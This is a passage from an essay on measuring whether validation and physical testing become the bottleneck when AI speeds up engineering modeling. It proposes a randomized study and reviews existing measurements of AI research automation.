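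Mammograms are not engineering models, and those radiologists had no tool that looked for counterexamples. Lahiri describes a tool that looks for disagreements between candidate programs. It helped developers, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. For critical assumptions, it might be better if reviewers wrote down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, so that they can't just agree with it. That takes more time per assumption, and the regulator in Dave and colleagues' model already clears only three novel answers a day.

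## How to measure whether validation has become the bottleneck

The three views of what limits modeling predict different outcomes in real projects, so we can test which is right by observing those projects. A project's bottleneck is the stage that, if shortened, would most reduce the time from when someone requests a model to when it is accepted for a stated use.

In the earlier project, code and proofs take 40 days, while preparing the test track takes 30 days and happens at the same time. Testing and review then take another 30 days, so the project lasts 70 days. Making code and proofs 10% faster saves 4 days, and making testing and review 10% faster saves 3. Preparing the track faster saves nothing, so code and proofs are the bottleneck. Once AI cuts code and proofs to 4 days, the project lasts 60 days, and speeding them up further saves nothing. A 10% improvement in either track preparation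 or testing and review now saves 3 days.

Programmers use the same test to decide which part of a program to improve. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) describes a program that runs two functions in parallel, one taking 6.7 seconds and the other 6.4. Removing the longer one would make the program only 4.5% faster, because it would still have to wait for the other, and removing the shorter one would not make it any faster. The tool estimates such effects by pausing everything else whenever a chosen line of code runs, which has the same relative effect as speeding up that line. Sometimes speeding up a line slows the whole program because the line then interferes with other parts. Similarly, an AI could slow a modeling project by sending more new versions to a test track than it can handle.

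### Why time shares and queues can mislead

Validation's growing share of project time is only indirect evidence that it has become the bottleneck. In the 100-day project with sequential stages, AI cut code and proofs from 40 days to 4. The other stages' share rose from 60% to 94%, although they took as long as before and had always been the larger part. Shares are a good guide only when the steps don't overlap. In the Sandia model by Hardwick and colleagues, which adds up hours, if a step takes 32% of the time, making it 1% faster saves about 0.32% of the total.

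Queue length is no more reliable. If a team submits ten versions when it needs to test only one, the queue for the track grows, but the version that matters may be first in line. A short queue may mean only that engineers have given up asking for slots. Equipment can also be in constant use without delaying anything. *Performance bottlenecks detection through microarchitectural sensitivity* (2024) gives the example of a processor in which one of the channels that carry instructions is saturated, yet the program would run no faster if that channel had spare capacity.

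Different warning signs can also point to different stages. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) scores the steps of chip production on several such signs. One step had a severe queue and strongly predicted how long a batch would take. Another had no queue but had very unpredictable processing and a lot of rework, and a third had the highest workload.

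DeBardeleben advises organizations to look for the part of their workflow that produces work faster than the next part can handle. This is a sensible way to find possible bottlenecks, but confirming one requires speeding up the next part and checking whether accepted models arrive sooner.

### A workable study

Suppose that several organizations need models of comparable machines. A random draw decides which teams use AI for code and proofs and which work in the ordinary way. A second draw gives half the teams in each group priority at the test track. If priority halves the 30 days of getting the track ready, the project from the start of this section takes:

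| | Ordinary track access | Priority track access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modeling | 70 days | 70 days |
| AI-assisted modeling | 60 days | 45 days |

Priority access to the track saves no time without AI but saves 15 days with it, so here AI has made track access a bottleneck. Another random draw could give some teams extra hours from expert reviewers, to test whether human judgement is the bottleneck.

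The number of projects needed depends on how much their durations vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a speedup S at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × (s / ln S)²

projects, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project time. If project times vary as widely as the Sandia estimates, a speedup of 1.56 takes about 18 projects per group when the standard deviation is half the average and 55 when it equals the average. Finding out whether track priority helps AI-assisted teams more than others takes about four times as many projects for an effect of the same size. Researchers should therefore start with small machines, such as model cars, that a team can model and test within weeks.

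All teams have to meet the same validation standard, which researchers should set before the draw. The standard should specify the required confidence rather than the number of tests. If every team had to make 3,000 wet stops, a proof couldn't reduce that number, and the study couldn't detect the benefit that supporters of easy formalization expect. A better standard would be 95% confidence that fewer than one wet stop in 1,000 falls below 4 m/s². Teams could then argue for fewer stops, and reviewers who don't know which teams used AI would judge their arguments.

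Each time work enters a stage, the team needs to record when it arrived, when someone started on it, when they finished and, if it had been there before, why it came back. Process mining, which reconstructs a workflow from such logs, can separate working time from waiting time. *Removing Operational Friction Using Process Mining* (2021) does this for a car production line, separating the time spent working on a car at a station from the time the car waits for the station. In a modeling project, the same method would distinguish a two-day brake test from a three-week wait for the track.

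The log also has to show the step where each error arose and the step where someone found it. Hardwick and colleagues recommended collecting this information as a follow-up to their survey, because an analyst who goes back from a late step has often discovered a problem created much earlier. If b = 6 turns out to be wrong on a wet road, the error arose in choosing assumptions, so the time spent repeating the track test should be counted under that step. A log that showed only where errors were found would make testing look like the problem. Errors in AI-written code also need to be traced to the step where they arose. Shi and Zhang found agents that copied every setting from a tutorial and missed conditions implied by the request.

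### What each view predicts

Researchers would compare time to acceptance, the number of physical tests, failures after acceptance, and cost. The time comparison has to include projects that are never accepted, or a group that abandons its hardest projects will look fast. The number of tests covers data collection and validation, including repeats. To count failures, the researchers would check every accepted model against the same physical tests, which the teams had not seen. Cost includes staff, AI use, test equipment and the reviewers' time.

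Checking results after acceptance matters because a process can run smoothly and still give a wrong result. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an automated laboratory whose published result later needed a correction. It concludes that researchers must check what material such a laboratory made, and whether the material is new, separately from whether the workflow succeeded.

| | Physical evidence is the limit | Formalization was the limit | Human judgement is the limit |
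|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acceptance | AI saves little, track priority much more | AI saves a lot, even with ordinary track access | AI saves little, extra reviewers much more |
| Physical tests | About as many as before | Far fewer | About as many, some of them on the wrong question |
| Failures after acceptance | No change | No increase, despite fewer tests | More, unless reviewers get extra time |
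| Cost | Falls slightly, and tests dominate the rest | Falls sharply | Falls slightly, and experts' hours dominate the rest |
| Result that would count against the view | AI-assisted teams need less than half the time with ordinary track access | Teams need as many tests as before, or run fewer and have more failures | AI-assisted models pass review quickly, with no extra reviewers and no more failures |

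The 50% threshold comes from Amdahl's law. If data and experiments take more than half of a project's time, AI can't halve the total by accelerating everything else.

The study could include projects that ordinary teams had turned down as too laborious and count how many produce an accepted model. This would capture gains from models that nobody used to build.

### Systems with plenty of data and systems with rare failures

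Whether validation has become the bottleneck may well depend on the kind of system. DeBardeleben expects the answer to differ even between programs in the same laboratory. Test data for weather models already exist, so faster coding and training should lead to earlier acceptance. Brakes that may fail once in a million stops can't be accepted until the test stops have been made or there is a convincing reason to make fewer of them.

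*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how far costs in different fields had diverged before AI agents. The cost of reading a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Because an average over two such fields would not describe either one, the study should sort projects into three groups before the draw: those whose intended use is covered by existing data, those that need only a few new tests, and those whose approval depends on rare failures.

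The intended use matters as much as the system in this sorting because old records can't reliably predict behavior under new conditions without further assumptions, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

The study can also miss rare failures. If 50 accepted models each pass 100 trials, the 3/p rule excludes only average failure rates above about one in 1,700. Researchers could also plant known faults in the machines or models and count how many each team finds before acceptance. This would let them compare the teams' ability to find faults, but not estimate the finished product's failure rate.

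### The nearest existing measurements

AI developers have begun to measure their own research stage by stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses these categories. In a November update of the same name, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

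Formal modeling lacks comparable figures and would benefit from them, but a success rate doesn't measure how much sooner a project finishes. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In the September data, which leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Random assignment would remove this kind of ambiguity.

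A study should track projects instead of equipment, as an episode at OpenAI shows. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other work absorbed about 85% of the freed computing power, so a study that measured only how busy the processors were would have found almost no effect.

Other developers publish less. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports automation levels only as shares of all tasks. The paper calls for figures on each task category. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, gives its contributors' own ratings of autonomy, which are high for experimentation and deployment and low for designing the model's architecture. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends also reporting how well people perform the same tasks and how long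 they take. None of these measurements includes a physical test.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned engineering teams to work with or without AI and followed their models to acceptance. The factory simulation study compared its agents with only two models built by hand. The nearest large controlled trial is a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe in *The jagged frontier*. AI made the consultants' work faster and better on tasks within its capabilities. On one task just outside them, the consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. An engineering trial would need to look for the same pattern, since AI could speed up the code and still lead a team to a wrong assumption.

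Shi and Zhang want benchmarks to report separately whether a simulation ran, whether it met the benchmark's criterion and whether its physics is valid. Even FoamBench's strict score compares one simulation with another, not with a measured flow, so it covers only the first stage of modeling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that agents do much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmarks favor tasks a computer can grade.

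### Programmes that could supply the data

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the best placed to make this measurement. It runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 it still had money to allocate to applications, which may include energy, transport and medical devices. Ammann wants users to be able to evaluate the results against existing baselines. The planned database would keep abandoned branches of a model as well as successful ones, so it could record many return visits automatically. ARIA would still have to add records of physical tests and review, and fund ordinary teams for comparison.

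Los Alamos could supply data on physical experiments, because its agents already run simulations in a laboratory that also has experimental facilities. DeBardeleben proposes that every request for an experiment include which uncertainty it would reduce and how either result would change the campaign. With those records, the laboratory could count how many tests changed a decision. Sandia could repeat its 2004 survey with logs instead of estimates. The NRC already publishes planned and actual dates for its reviews.

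These programmes would need to start soon. DeBardeleben warns that people can't reliably reconstruct the history of a long agent run afterward. Teams willing to work without AI may also become hard to find. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If engineers become as reluctant to give up AI, the comparison group may have to use last year's AI instead of none.
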